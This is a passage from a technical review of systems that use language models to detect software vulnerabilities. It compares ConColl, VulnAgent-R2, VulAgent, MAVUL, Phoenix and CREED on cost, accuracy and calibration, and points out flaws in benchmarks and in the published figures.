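| 2 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.5 | go on |
| 3 | one vote | two votes | – | – | safe |

ConColl gets this function right after five calls. At stage 2 the model already had the right answer, but not by a wide enough margin. If the model had put 0.86 on "Yes" and 0.10 on "No" at stage 1, the gap of 0.76 would have cleared the threshold. ConColl would then have flagged a safe function after one call, with no later stage to correct the error.

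Tsai and colleagues describe a real case in which the later stages helped. The code was a short function from Python's source that returns an object, or `None` if the object is missing. GPT-3.5 classified it as vulnerable at stages 1 and 2, but the vote correctly cleared it. Tsai and colleagues also warn that the confidence scores at such intermediate steps are "not sufficiently reliable", which is odd because ConColl uses confidence scores to decide when to escalate.

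### The best F1 and a middling accuracy

The main test uses TreeVul_Ext, a set of functions from 20 C and C++ projects. *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) introduced its 386 test functions, of which 193 are vulnerable and 193 safe, according to *Beyond ChatGPT* (Widyasari, Lo and Liao, 2024). The safe ones are a random sample of functions that no security fix had changed, which makes the test easier than PrimeVul's pairs of flaw and fix. Widyasari, Lo and Liao ran six models on the set, showing each model six labelled examples per function. Tsai and colleagues took most of their baselines from that work.

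ConColl had an F1 of 72.3%, a recall of 96.8%, a precision of 57.7% and an accuracy of 62.9%. It found 187 of the 193 vulnerable functions, and at that precision it must have flagged about 324 of the 386 functions tested (187 / 0.577).

| System | Flagged (of 386) | Real flaws found (of 193) | False alarms (of 193) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 386 | 193 | 193 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
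| GPT-3.5, one call | 93 | 71 | 22 | 62.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o, one call | 199 | 133 | 66 | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| CodeBERTa (small trained model) | 287 | 166 | 121 | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| Majority vote of six models | 132 | 104 | 28 | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| ConColl | 324 | 187 | 137 | 62.9% | 72.3% |

ConColl is first on F1 and third of six on accuracy. It labelled 243 functions correctly, one more than a single GPT-3.5 call with examples. The cascade moved GPT-3.5 from flagging too few functions to flagging too many, finding 116 more flaws but raising 115 more false alarms. Picking 231 functions at random from those the single call hadn't flagged would have found about 96 flaws and raised about 135 false alarms, so the extra flags were somewhat better than guesses.

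GPT-4o, with one call per function, found fewer flaws but raised fewer than half as many false alarms, and it labelled 17 more functions correctly. The vote of six different models was the most accurate. Tsai and colleagues list its accuracy as 68.4%, but that figure is for a version without Llama 3 70B, one of the six. The original GPT-4 did better still on about half of the same test set. *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* reports that it reached 75.5% accuracy and an F1 of 76.4% with a prompt containing examples of the 25 most dangerous flaw types. GPT-3.5 reached 59.1% accuracy on the full set with the same prompt. Changing the underlying model made far more difference here than adding stages.

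If one function in 100 were vulnerable and these rates held, ConColl would find 97 flaws in 10,000 functions, with about 73 false alarms for every flaw found. The single GPT-3.5 call would find 37, with about 31 false alarms for every flaw found.

A small second test used 20 vulnerable and 98 safe functions written in Kotlin, a programming language common in Android apps. Tsai and colleagues split the data at random ten times and averaged the results.

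| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| GPT with a few examples | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| ConColl | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.29, so ConColl has some skill. Its 0.01 lead over GPT given a few examples means nothing, because each round tested only about 24 functions, about four of them vulnerable, and missing one flaw lowered recall by about 25 points. The two again differ mostly in how much they flag, with ConColl flagging about a third of the safe functions and GPT with examples about an eighth.

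### What the gates save

A cascade is meant to save time, so Tsai and colleagues measured how long each stage took when run alone on all 386 functions. The times are presumably in minutes and seconds.

| Setting | F1 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 70.4% | $0.15 | 3:28 |
| Stage 2 only | 71.3% | $0.40 | 4:20 |
| Stage 3 only | 72.5% | $1.13 | 10:56 |
| Full cascade | 72.3% | $0.66 | 6:15 |

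The cascade's F1 is within 0.2 points of the vote's, at 58% of the cost. All four settings are cheap. The cascade costs about 0.17 cents per function, a fifth of what VulTrial cost on the same model, though the two were tested on different code.

Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the average cost of each stage per function, *r*₂ the share of functions that reach stage 2 and *r*₃ the share that reach stage 3. Every function pays for stage 1, and the others pay as they go, so

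expected cost per function = *c*₁ + *r*₂*c*₂ + *r*₃*c*₃

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the two-stage version of the cost formula, which is the base model's cost plus the share of deferred questions times the large model's cost.

Tsai and colleagues do not report how many functions reached each stage, but the formula limits the possibilities. Assume that each function costs the same at a given stage. The totals then give 0.66 = 0.15 + 0.40*r*₂ + 1.13*r*₃, or 0.40*r*₂ + 1.13*r*₃ = 0.51. No function reaches stage 3 without passing through stage 2, so *r*₂ lies somewhere between *r*₃ and 1:

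- If every function reached stage 2, *r*₃ = 0.11 / 1.13, or about 10%.
- If every function that reached stage 2 also went on to stage 3, *r*₃ = 0.51 / 1.53, or about 33%.

So between 38 and 129 of the 386 functions went to the vote. The same calculation with running times gives a lower share, 18% or less, and no pair of shares satisfies both equations. The most likely reason is that long functions are deferred more often. A long prompt costs more but hardly delays a one-word answer, so the dollar figures would then overstate how many functions went to the vote.

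The savings are real, but the two later stages improve F1 only slightly. If the number of flaws found stayed at 187 throughout, stage 1's F1 of 70.4% implies that it flagged about 338 functions, against 324 for the full cascade. The later stages would then have removed about 14 of roughly 151 false alarms, a difference that a test of this size cannot distinguish from chance. Someone content with an F1 of 70% could have stopped after stage 1, having spent $0.15.

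A cascade can also cost more than it saves. A function that reaches stage 3 goes through all three stages and costs about 0.44 cents in total, compared with 0.29 cents if it had gone straight to the vote. ConColl did not test a two-stage cascade. For the same $0.66, it could have skipped stage 2 and sent 45% of the functions from stage 1 directly to the vote.

### Which mistakes a gate can catch

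Escalation changes the result only for functions passed to later stages. The gain in accuracy is therefore the share of functions escalated, multiplied by how much more accurate the later stages are than stage 1 on those functions. For escalation to help, stage 1 must be wrong more often where its confidence is low, and the later stages must be right where stage 1 was wrong.

Errors that stage 1 accepts limit the accuracy of the whole system, because later stages can't correct them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stage 1 accepts 60% of functions and is wrong on 30% of those. Then 18% of all verdicts are wrong, and accuracy can't exceed 82% even if the vote on the rest is perfect. ReasonVul has the same weakness, though it uses agreement among its agents instead of confidence to decide which verdicts to accept.

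Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the rate of success, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A gate can work without calibration as long as right answers tend to score above wrong ones. If every score is too high by the same amount, for example, a higher threshold fixes the problem. Calibration becomes necessary when somebody has to set the threshold in advance or use one threshold for different models and projects.

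Some evidence supports ConColl's choice of score. The alternative is to ask a model how sure it is, which *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found to be much worse. On a hard multiple-choice test, the models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. But token probabilities aren't reliable either. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) cites recent work in which confidence from token probabilities or self-assessment often failed to match whether generated code worked, and calls the subject underexplored in software engineering.

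In vulnerability detection, a model's confidence may reflect a habitual bias towards one answer. *Calibration Without Comprehension* tested models on Linux kernel code and scored how strongly each one leaned towards one kind of error. The scores ran from −85.5 to +94.8 points, and the biases stayed the same on code published after the models' training. Fine-tuning shifted the point at which a model switches its answer but did not improve its judgement. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable will presumably do so with a wide gap, so a gate will let those answers through.

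ConColl was right more often when it answered "No" than when it answered "Yes". Of the 324 functions it flagged, 187 (58%) were vulnerable, while 56 of the 62 it cleared (90%) were safe. It nevertheless applies the same thresholds to both answers. A stricter threshold for "Yes" seems the obvious fix, and a filter cascade goes further by letting only code judged safe exit early. Lbath and Amini plan a similar system. Their probe, which reads a model's internal activations, would screen functions and send only the high-risk ones to an expensive agent, using a threshold that depends on the project and the function. They will count this as a success if it finds more vulnerabilities than the agent alone for a given number of escalations.

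Fanconi and van der Schaar handle calibration as a separate step. They ask a model whether an answer is correct, take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", and fit a small statistical model on 100 labelled answers to turn this raw score into a probability of being right. Their cascade, unlike ConColl, also sends the question to a human if the uncertainty is still too high after the large model has answered. In an audit, that last stage is the expensive one because the human is a security engineer with limited time. ConColl's $0.66 cost doesn't include the time someone spends on its 137 false alarms.

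### A third stage rarely pays

ConColl has three stages, and its paper gives no reason for that number beyond the idea that harder cases deserve more reasoning. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested the choice of stages directly on mathematics, coding and factual questions. Using eight models and nine confidence scores, Bouchard searched for the best sequence of models and thresholds at each of 500 budgets, choosing the cascade on half the questions and testing it on the other half.

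Cascades of two models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. With the probability margin, one of the nine scores and the kind of measure ConColl uses, two models gained 2.8 to 8.2 points, and allowing a third slightly lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks. Overfitting explains only part of why more models didn't help. When Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting could not lower the measured accuracy, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

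The explanation lies in what the score measures. For a cascade of two models, let π₁ be the first model's accuracy and π₂ the second's. Let *A*₁ be the chance that the first model's score is higher on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, where 0.5 means that the score carries no information. *A*₂ is the chance that this same score is higher on a question the *second* model gets right than on one it gets wrong. Bouchard proves that the gain over escalating the same number of questions at random, averaged over all possible numbers, is

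π₁(1 − π₁)(*A*₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(*A*₂ − ½)

Suppose both models are 60% accurate and *A*₁ is 0.70. If the score barely predicts whether the second model is correct, with *A*₂ at 0.55, the average gain is 0.24 × (0.20 − 0.05), or 3.6 points. If *A*₂ is also 0.70, the gain is zero, because the score then only measures how hard the question is. The gate escalates questions that the second model will also get wrong.

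Bouchard checked this by simulating scores with an *A*₁ of 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 in the real cascades. With these scores, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. The benefit disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, even though *A*₁ was still 0.90.

None of the five benchmarks is about vulnerabilities, but ConColl is probably a worse case than the ones Bouchard studied. All its stages run on GPT-3.5, so a function that confuses the model at stage 1 will often confuse it again when it is given three different roles. Only the examples retrieved at stage 2 add new information.

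Bouchard also derives a rule for setting thresholds. At the best setting, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of later cost is the same at every threshold. If an extra cent improved accuracy more at the first threshold than at the second, the operator should escalate more cases at the first and fewer at the second. A search based on this rule came within 0.07 points of trying every possible threshold. Tsai and colleagues leave better thresholds to future work.

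### VulnAgent-R2: paying for the next most useful step

Meng, Wu and Wang's (2026) *VulnAgent-R2*, the successor to their VulnAgent-X, audits a function with access to the rest of the repository. It replaces fixed stages with a scheduler that, at each step, picks the action with the highest expected benefit per unit of tokens and time, such as fetching more code, calling another agent or running a test. This is close to Bouchard's rule, applied one step at a time.

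A small trained model first estimates how risky the function is. Agents running on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then examine data flow, control flow and memory safety, and a sceptic searches for evidence against their claims. For riskier functions, or when agents disagree, a separate scorer reassesses each claim after the code is changed, for example by hiding the cited lines. If confidence is still in the middle, the system tries to build and run a test. It attempts this for 21.6% of samples, gets a runnable test for 68.9% of those, and treats a failed build as inconclusive. A formula then combines all the evidence into one calibrated confidence score.

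These are the results on PrimeVul's ordinary, unpaired functions, of which about 3% are vulnerable. The tokens are the average per function.

| Variant | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calibration error | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnAgent-R2 | 0.402 | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.061 | 9,410 |
| Every step on every function | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.388 | 0.063 | 15,240 |
| Without calibration | 0.391 | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.148 | 9,160 |
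| Without the sceptic | 0.333 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.112 | 8,780 |
| One agent | 0.268 | 0.214 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 5,690 |

Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and actual success rate. The scheduler uses 38% fewer tokens and lowers F1 by 0.003. This is better evidence for gating than ConColl's table, because the version that uses more tokens is much more accurate than the one that uses fewer, so gating has a gain to preserve. The sceptic, a critic, removes about a quarter of the false alarms and loses almost no real flaws.

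VulnAgent-X had an F1 of 0.347 on the same data, and the gain of 0.038 is larger than chance would explain. On JITVUL, VulnAgent-R2 scored 0.606 and VulnAgent-X scored 0.581. Meng and colleagues also ran ConColl, which they call "ConfColl", and report 0.323 on PrimeVul, compared with 0.231 when the same model was asked directly. But their version runs on Qwen, can search the repository and makes 5.5 tool calls on average, so it shares little with the original beyond the idea.

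Flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.06 here, so 0.385 is a better result than it looks beside ConColl's 72.3%. On PrimeVul's full test set, the published rates would mean the system found about 257 flaws and raised 383 false alarms, or 1.5 false alarms per flaw found. At a stricter setting, with precision of 0.561 and recall of 0.214, it would find about 149 flaws with a false positive rate just under 0.5%. CodeBERT found 78 with that rate capped at 0.5%.

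Two details call for caution. First, Meng and colleagues count 1,968 repositories in PrimeVul, but the dataset has 755 projects. Second, one of the scorer's changes replaces the code with an older fixed version "when available". Fixed versions exist mainly for functions that once had a flaw, so having one could hint at the answer. Meng and colleagues kept the test vulnerabilities out of the scorer's training data, but that does not rule out this kind of leak. They also report no results on PrimeVul's pairs, where such a hint would be hardest to use because both versions of a function share the same history.

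## VulAgent: testing each suspicion against the rest of the program

Wang and colleagues object to how GPTLens, iAudit, MuCoLD and VulTrial filter out false alarms. In all four, an agent explains its answer and other agents assess the explanation. The reviewers may reread the function, but they don't look anything up elsewhere in the program, so they may accept a persuasive argument for a flaw that can't occur. VulAgent (no relation to VulnAgent-R2) turns each suspicion into a testable claim about the program, then looks for code that contradicts it.

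### From suspicion to hypothesis

VulAgent numbers the lines of the function and works through five stages:

1. *Detection.* A dispatcher chooses among ten specialised detectors. Three always run: one scans for suspicious patterns, one follows data and control through the function, and one checks pointers and buffers. The other seven, for example for authentication or cryptography, run only if the code seems to call for them. All ten report freely, since later stages are supposed to remove their mistakes.
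2. *Merging.* An aggregator combines reports that name the same CWE and the same dangerous line.
3. *Hypothesis.* For each remaining report, a planner lists the conditions that must hold for an attack to work and traces one path from data the attacker controls to the dangerous line. It may not drop a report because it notices a protective check. It adds the check to the conditions instead.
4. *Checking the conditions.* Another agent compares each condition with the surrounding program and marks it valid, plausible or contradicted. If a necessary condition is contradicted, the hypothesis is dropped.
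5. *Checking for guards.* The last agent assumes the remaining conditions hold and asks whether anything on the path, such as a bounds check or an early return, stops the attack.

VulAgent flags the function if at least one hypothesis survives. For `read_entry`, the hypothesis would be an out-of-bounds read, with a path from the parameter `id` to the table lookup. Its conditions would be that `id` can be negative and that an outsider can choose it. In the repaired version, stage 5 should find the check for negative numbers and drop the hypothesis. In the vulnerable version, the hypothesis should survive unless stage 4 finds that every caller rejects negative numbers.

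The surrounding code comes from static analysis. For PrimeVul, Wang and colleagues used Joern, a tool that finds which functions call each other and how data moves between them.

### A length check two functions away

The paper's main example is the chain of three functions from the beginning of this reference. The function under test copies its input into a global buffer with `strcpy`, a C function that copies the whole text regardless of its length. VulAgent hypothesizes an overflow, with the condition that "input is too long". The call graph leads back to the function that rejects anything longer than 256 characters, so stage 4 marks the condition as contradicted and drops the hypothesis.

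The refutation has a gap, however, because `strcpy` also copies the zero byte that ends a C string. An input of exactly 256 characters passes the check but needs 257 bytes. The example does not give the buffer's size, but if it is 256 bytes, this input overflows it by one byte and VulAgent has cleared a vulnerable function. Testing the condition "input is too long" is only safe if the condition states the maximum length.

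VulTrial made five accusations, all wrong, against a repaired function in the networking library libevent that joins a host name to a domain suffix. One was that the suffix could overflow the new buffer, although the function includes the suffix's length when it allocates the memory. VulAgent's detectors raised similar suspicions, but its later stages dismissed them. Wang and colleagues don't say what VulAgent did with the vulnerable version of the function.

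VulAgent wrongly flagged a repaired function in the graphics library cairo because it could not rule out that an attacker controlled a list of drawing positions, or that a buffer was too small. Other parts of cairo guarantee that neither happens, but those guarantees were not in its context. Conditions that VulAgent can neither confirm nor refute stay "plausible", and plausible hypotheses go on to the next stage. ReasonVul, by contrast, clears a function when its agents can't agree.

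### Five systems on one backbone

The paper's main table is unusual in this field because it compares a single agent, MuCoLD (listed as LLM-MultiRole), GPTLens, VulTrial and VulAgent using the same model, GPT-4o, and the same two test sets. The first test set is PrimeVul's 435 pairs. The second comes from SVEN, a hand-checked collection of 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in C, C++ and Python, covering nine CWEs. Only a tenth of SVEN is reserved for testing, and the published percentages match a test of 83 pairs.

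Many of the table's figures are inconsistent with each other. On PrimeVul, MuCoLD's F1 is listed as 65.7%, but no detector with its P-C and P-R could exceed 64.1%. GPTLens's F1 is listed as 18.8%, but its pair outcomes imply about 58%. The GPT-3.5 rows for GPTLens and VulTrial repeat the GPT-4o P-C and P-R. The GPT-4o results on SVEN are sound, apart from slight rounding errors. The version below therefore uses only the GPT-4o results and calculates accuracy from the pair outcomes. For GPTLens on PrimeVul, it uses the originally published P-R of 6.4%, because the table's 6.76% does not correspond to a whole number of pairs.

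| System | PrimeVul P-C | PrimeVul P-R | PrimeVul accuracy | SVEN pairs correct (of 83) | SVEN pairs reversed | SVEN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9.2% | 6.7% | 51.3% | 1 | 2 | 49.4% |
| MuCoLD | 1.6% | 6.4% | 47.6% | 3 | 10 | 45.8% |
| GPTLens | 10.1% | 6.4% | 51.8% | 3 | 3 | 50.0% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 11.4% | 53.6% | 4 | 1 | 51.8% |
| VulAgent | 26.6% | 10.1% | 58.3% | 22 | 5 | 60.2% |

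VulAgent labelled about 116 PrimeVul pairs correctly and reversed the labels in 44. The paper reports 58.6% accuracy, slightly above the 58.3% that these counts imply. VulAgent's lead over VulTrial is about 2.5 standard errors on PrimeVul and 2.6 on SVEN, so it is probably not due to chance. If one function in 100 were vulnerable, a reviewer would read about 68 false alarms per real flaw at VulAgent's PrimeVul rates, compared with 87 at VulTrial's.

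On SVEN, VulAgent's P-C of 26.5% is 5.5 times VulTrial's 4.82%, but the counts are small, at 22 pairs and 4. VulTrial scored so low because it flagged 161 of the 166 functions as vulnerable. VulAgent flagged 109, including 46 of the 83 repaired functions, which is still far too many false alarms for practical use.

MuCoLD reversed 28 PrimeVul pairs and got only 7 right, significantly worse than guessing. Semgrep, a static analyser that the paper includes for comparison, reversed 8% of the pairs and got none right. These reversals may happen because fixes add code, which gives a detector more to flag.

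The largest share of correct reports came from a much simpler system, a small code model called UniXcoder that the team fine-tuned. It found only 12 of SVEN's 83 flaws but raised just one false alarm. That is too few to estimate a reliable false-alarm rate, and unlike VulAgent, the model needs labelled training data. Still, someone with time to check only a few reports might prefer it.

The comparison may also favour VulAgent. The PrimeVul results for VulTrial and the single agent match those that Widyasari and colleagues published earlier, when both systems received only the function. If those results were copied, VulAgent could look up callers and the other two could not, although Wang and colleagues say they gave the same context to every method that depends on it.

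### What the checks remove

Removing either of the two checking stages raises the false positive rate sharply. These are the PrimeVul results, with recall calculated from the published rates:

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulAgent | 53.3% | 36.8% | 58.3% |
| Without the condition check | 66.4% | 61.2% | 52.6% |
| Without the guard check | 68.6% | 65.0% | 51.8% |

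With only one of the two checks, VulAgent is no more accurate than VulTrial. The guard check cuts false positives by about 28 points and recall by 15, which is a good trade. The condition check mattered less on SVEN, where removing it lowered accuracy only to 56.6%. The team did not test a version with neither check, which would have measured what the detectors achieve alone.

Another test, on SVEN, evaluates checking separately from search. The team gave every system the correct CWE and the same retrieved context, and asked whether the function contained that flaw. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

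| System | Flaws found (of 83) | Repaired versions flagged (of 83) | Correct labels (of 166) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 61 | 41 | 103 |
| VulTrial | 48 | 33 | 98 |
| VulAgent | 36 | 17 | 102 |

The single question was as accurate as VulAgent's chain of checks. VulAgent's reports were more often correct, with 36 real flaws and 17 false alarms, compared with 61 real flaws and 41 false alarms for the single question. But VulAgent missed more than half of the flaws. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted validation is necessary to curb false alarms, which is fair if false alarms matter much more than missed flaws.

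The result also suggests that much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Without the hint, a single agent labelled 82 SVEN functions correctly, and with the hint and the context it labelled 103. VulAgent's count rose only from 100 to 102. Its detectors may therefore help mainly by asking about specific kinds of flaw. The paper doesn't test the natural alternative of asking one direct question for each common CWE. That approach might raise a false alarm for nearly every function, since each extra question is another chance to be wrong.

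VulAgent generated an average of 7,037 output tokens per function over 8.8 calls, compared with 3,119 tokens for VulTrial and 2,264 for GPTLens. On PrimeVul it labelled about 41 more functions correctly than VulTrial but generated about 3.4 million more tokens, or some 83,000 for each additional correct label. These counts exclude input tokens, although most calls include the function again. The team did not give VulTrial an equal token budget.

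VulAgent's accuracy depended little on which language model it used. On SVEN, it was between 59.6% and 60.2% with GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-235B, though GPT-4o flagged 55% of repaired functions as vulnerable and the other two flagged about 30%. On PrimeVul, DeepSeek was the least accurate at 54.5% because it found fewer flaws.

### Did the context help?

If VulAgent's advantage comes from checking the rest of the program, it should do worse without that context. On PrimeVul, P-C was 28.7% with context and 17.5% without. But these scores come from different functions, because the dataset has context for only some pairs and the team compared those pairs with the rest. The paper reports that 304 of the 435 pairs had context, but the percentages fit 355 pairs with context and 80 without. VPS was 18 points with context and 10 without, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors. Functions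 for which Joern can extract context may also be easier for other reasons.

SVEN is the fairer test because VulAgent judged the same 83 pairs with and without context. Context raised the number of correct pairs from 17 to 22 (P-C from 20.5% to 26.5%) and lowered reversed pairs from 6 to 5. VulAgent labelled 100 functions correctly with context and 94 without it, a gain that could easily be chance in a test of this size. VulTrial labelled 86 correctly, so more than half of VulAgent's lead on SVEN seems to come from something other than context, such as the specialised detectors, the guard check or the larger number of calls.

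Results on SVEN may also understate how much good context could help. According to the paper's algorithm, the tool that builds SVEN's context collects the file's imports and the functions that the tested function calls. It doesn't collect the function's *callers*, although the accompanying description mentions them. If the algorithm is accurate, VulAgent could not have found evidence like the length check in the `strcpy` example.

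VulAgent found every SQL injection in SVEN but also flagged 80% of the repaired versions. A database query built from a parameter looks suspicious, and whether it is safe often depends on code elsewhere that cleans the input. On PrimeVul, VulAgent did best on null pointer bugs (65% accuracy), where the protective check is usually in the function itself.

### MAVUL: fetching code on request

In VulAgent, a static tool gathers the context before the audit begins. In *MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which is built on GPT-4o, an analyst agent decides what to fetch. Its three tools list a function's callers, list the functions it calls, and retrieve the code of any of them. A second agent, the security architect, then reads the function under audit and a full record of the analyst's work. If it disagrees, it must cite evidence and say what the analyst should do next. The two continue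 for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, the analyst's last answer stands.

The paper gives the example of a C function that copies a block of data out of a file. The analyst fetched the caller, decided that the caller validated everything, and declared the function safe. The architect objected that the function checks the block's length only with `assert`, a test that programmers can switch off in released software. The analyst looked again and reported a buffer overflow, which the paper counts as correct. The analyst's summary of the objections does not mention another problem visible in the printed code. The function checks that the copy starts within the source table but not that it ends there.

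Li and colleagues tested MAVUL on 200 pairs from JITVUL and scored reasons as well as labels. A separate judge model, given the CVE and the patch, credits an answer about a vulnerable function only if it identifies the recorded flaw. The judge counts a repaired function as wrongly flagged only if the answer reports that same flaw. This is sensible because an auditor who flags the right function for the wrong reason has not found the flaw.

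Under this rule, MAVUL had the best P-C, 17.5%, against 13.5% for GPTLens and 8.0% for VulTrial. But it reversed 33.5% of pairs, so its accuracy was 42%, below both rivals and the 50% expected from random guessing. A single step-by-step prompt reversed 67% of pairs. That would mean it identified the recorded flaw in 9% of vulnerable functions but reported it in 74.5% of the repaired ones, which is hard to believe. The judge's prompt states the rules for both versions in one sentence, with the opposite instructions in brackets, and a judge that sometimes applied the wrong half would produce this pattern. But the team checked the judge by hand on 50 pairs and found it more than 95% accurate, so the cause remains unclear.

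Scoring by the plain labels gives more ordinary results:

| System | P-C | P-R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTLens | 6.0% | 3.5% | 51.3% |
| VulTrial | 22.0% | 12.0% | 55.0% |
| MAVUL | 24.0% | 10.0% | 57.0% |

MAVUL's lead over VulTrial is well within noise. The paper claims that both the tools and the architect are critical, because P-C fell to 9.0% without the tools and to 3.5% without the architect. These runs are poor evidence for either component. They used only the doubtful judge, and accuracy rose in both because P-R fell even further than P-C.

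### Can a function be judged alone?

All of these results depend on each function having a correct label. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, argue that the label usually can't be determined from the function alone. They surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% define the task as deciding whether an isolated function is vulnerable. Two security researchers then spent over 150 hours on 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable.

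Only 151 of the 300 contained the flaw. The researchers judged that confirming it required information from outside the function in all 151 cases. Most cases depended either on the arguments that callers pass or on the behaviour of other functions that the code calls. For example, one TensorFlow Lite function divides by `num_splits`, which crashes the program if the value is zero, and whether it can be zero depends on the callers.

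The team also took 90 functions labelled safe and, for each one, tried to imagine a program in which it would be dangerous. They succeeded for 82. In one example, a function that copies a web request crashes if a caller passes it a null pointer.

These results don't explain why detectors scored so well on the same datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, against 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, against 68%. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48%. At least on the first two datasets, a detector can reach most of the top score without understanding the code.

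The finding that all 151 flaws need context only partly undermines function-level tests, because it concerns what a reviewer needs to be certain of a flaw. By that standard, `read_entry` also depends on context, since every caller might reject negative numbers, but a competent reviewer would still flag it. Several detectors that read only the function have a VPS reliably above zero, which would be impossible if functions on their own carried no evidence. That evidence may only be a pattern in the data, such as fixes that add checks, but a missing check is also a legitimate reason for a reviewer to be suspicious.

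PrimeVul was not one of the three datasets, and its stricter labelling avoids many of the errors the team found. It still depends on context, because a fix confined to one function can repair a flaw that only makes sense when you look at the callers. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives an example from PJSIP, a library for internet calls. In CVE-2022-21723, a function reads the next character without checking for the end of the buffer. Confirming that the flaw is real requires one type definition and one caller.

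*VulContextBench* (2026) measures how much surrounding code helps a model identify a vulnerability. It contains 111 code changes that introduced a vulnerability, each with the surrounding code needed to recognise it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27.0% of attempts from the change alone and in 75.1% with the selected code. This is probably close to a best case, because the code was selected for its relevance to a known flaw, whereas an auditor has to find the relevant code without knowing the flaw.

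Adding more code indiscriminately does not have the same effect. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) presents evidence that attaching context does not solve the problem by itself, and *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) warns that models can ignore extra context or be misled by it. The latter also reports that on JITVUL, plain models often had a higher F1 than agents that fetched callers and callees, though the agents got more pairs right. The F1 advantage means little, because a model can score well on F1 by flagging nearly everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk quote a JITVUL result that fits this pattern, in which GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an F1 of 66% but got only 1% of pairs right.

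### Naming the flaw instead of labelling the function

Yes-or-no labels remain a problem even with complete context. In *Security Is Relative*, Wang and Huang (2026) found two identical copies of a function from mruby, an implementation of the Ruby programming language, in PrimeVul's paired test set. One is labelled safe because it is the fix for CVE-2022-0717, and the other is labelled vulnerable because it still contained CVE-2022-1276. Any consistent detector gets one of them wrong. They found ten such cross-CVE pairs sharing at least 75% of their text, too few to explain the low scores on 435 pairs.

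Their system, Phoenix, reaches a P-C of 64.4% on PrimeVul, which is not comparable with VulAgent's 26.6% because Phoenix uses information about the fix. It gives one agent the vulnerable function, its fix, the CVE description and the developer's commit message. That agent writes down the rule that the fix enforces, and a second agent then checks each version against the rule. Wang and Huang argue that this isn't a leak, because the second agent never sees the two versions together. But somebody searching for unknown flaws has neither the fix nor the rule. The score is better understood as a measure of how well a small model can check a function when it is told exactly what to look for. Phoenix still failed on more than a third of pairs, often because it accepted an inadequate check in the code.

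Risse and colleagues had suggested that a detector should state the conditions under which a function is vulnerable. Liu and Böhme (2026) later built such a detector, CREED, which they present in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. CREED is a single prompt that asks what the developer was assuming, whether the assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail. The developer of one login function assumed that returning the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password would hide who has an account. CREED recognised this assumption and noticed that the function does a slow calculation only for users who exist, so the response time reveals who has an account.

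The test used 50 recent vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model. A method got credit for a known flaw if at least one of its findings on the vulnerable version explained that flaw. It got a pair right only if it also did not report the flaw in the fixed version.

| Method | Known flaws explained (of 50) | Pairs correct (of 50) | Findings to read | Tokens per function |
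|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial | 21 | 20 | 69 | 17,300 |
| One step-by-step call | 27 | 27 | 141 | 2,700 |
| One call with built-in reasoning | 34 | 26 | 384 | 3,900 |
| CREED | 39 | 33 | 310 | 8,500 |

VulTrial found fewer flaws than a single step-by-step call, but it also gave the reader half as many findings. When Liu and Böhme used CREED as VulTrial's security researcher, the combination explained only 18 of the 50 flaws, against 39 for CREED alone, though it reduced the findings per flaw from 7.9 to 2.8. So the trial removed many real findings along with the false ones, the kind of filtering Wang and colleagues criticise. CREED's six-pair lead over the single step-by-step call is small for a test of this size, but its lead in flaws explained is more convincing.

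Liu and Böhme also read the first finding CREED reported for each function. Of these 50 findings, 37 were real and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, CREED had identified the dangerous condition correctly, but a caller or callee already prevented it. VulAgent's condition check is designed to catch this kind of mistake, while CREED leaves that check to the human reader.

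## TitanCA and Refute-or-Promote: staged review on real software

TitanCA and Refute-or-Promote search real software for unrecorded flaws. Maintainers' responses to the reports show how precise such a system is, but its recall remains mostly unknown.

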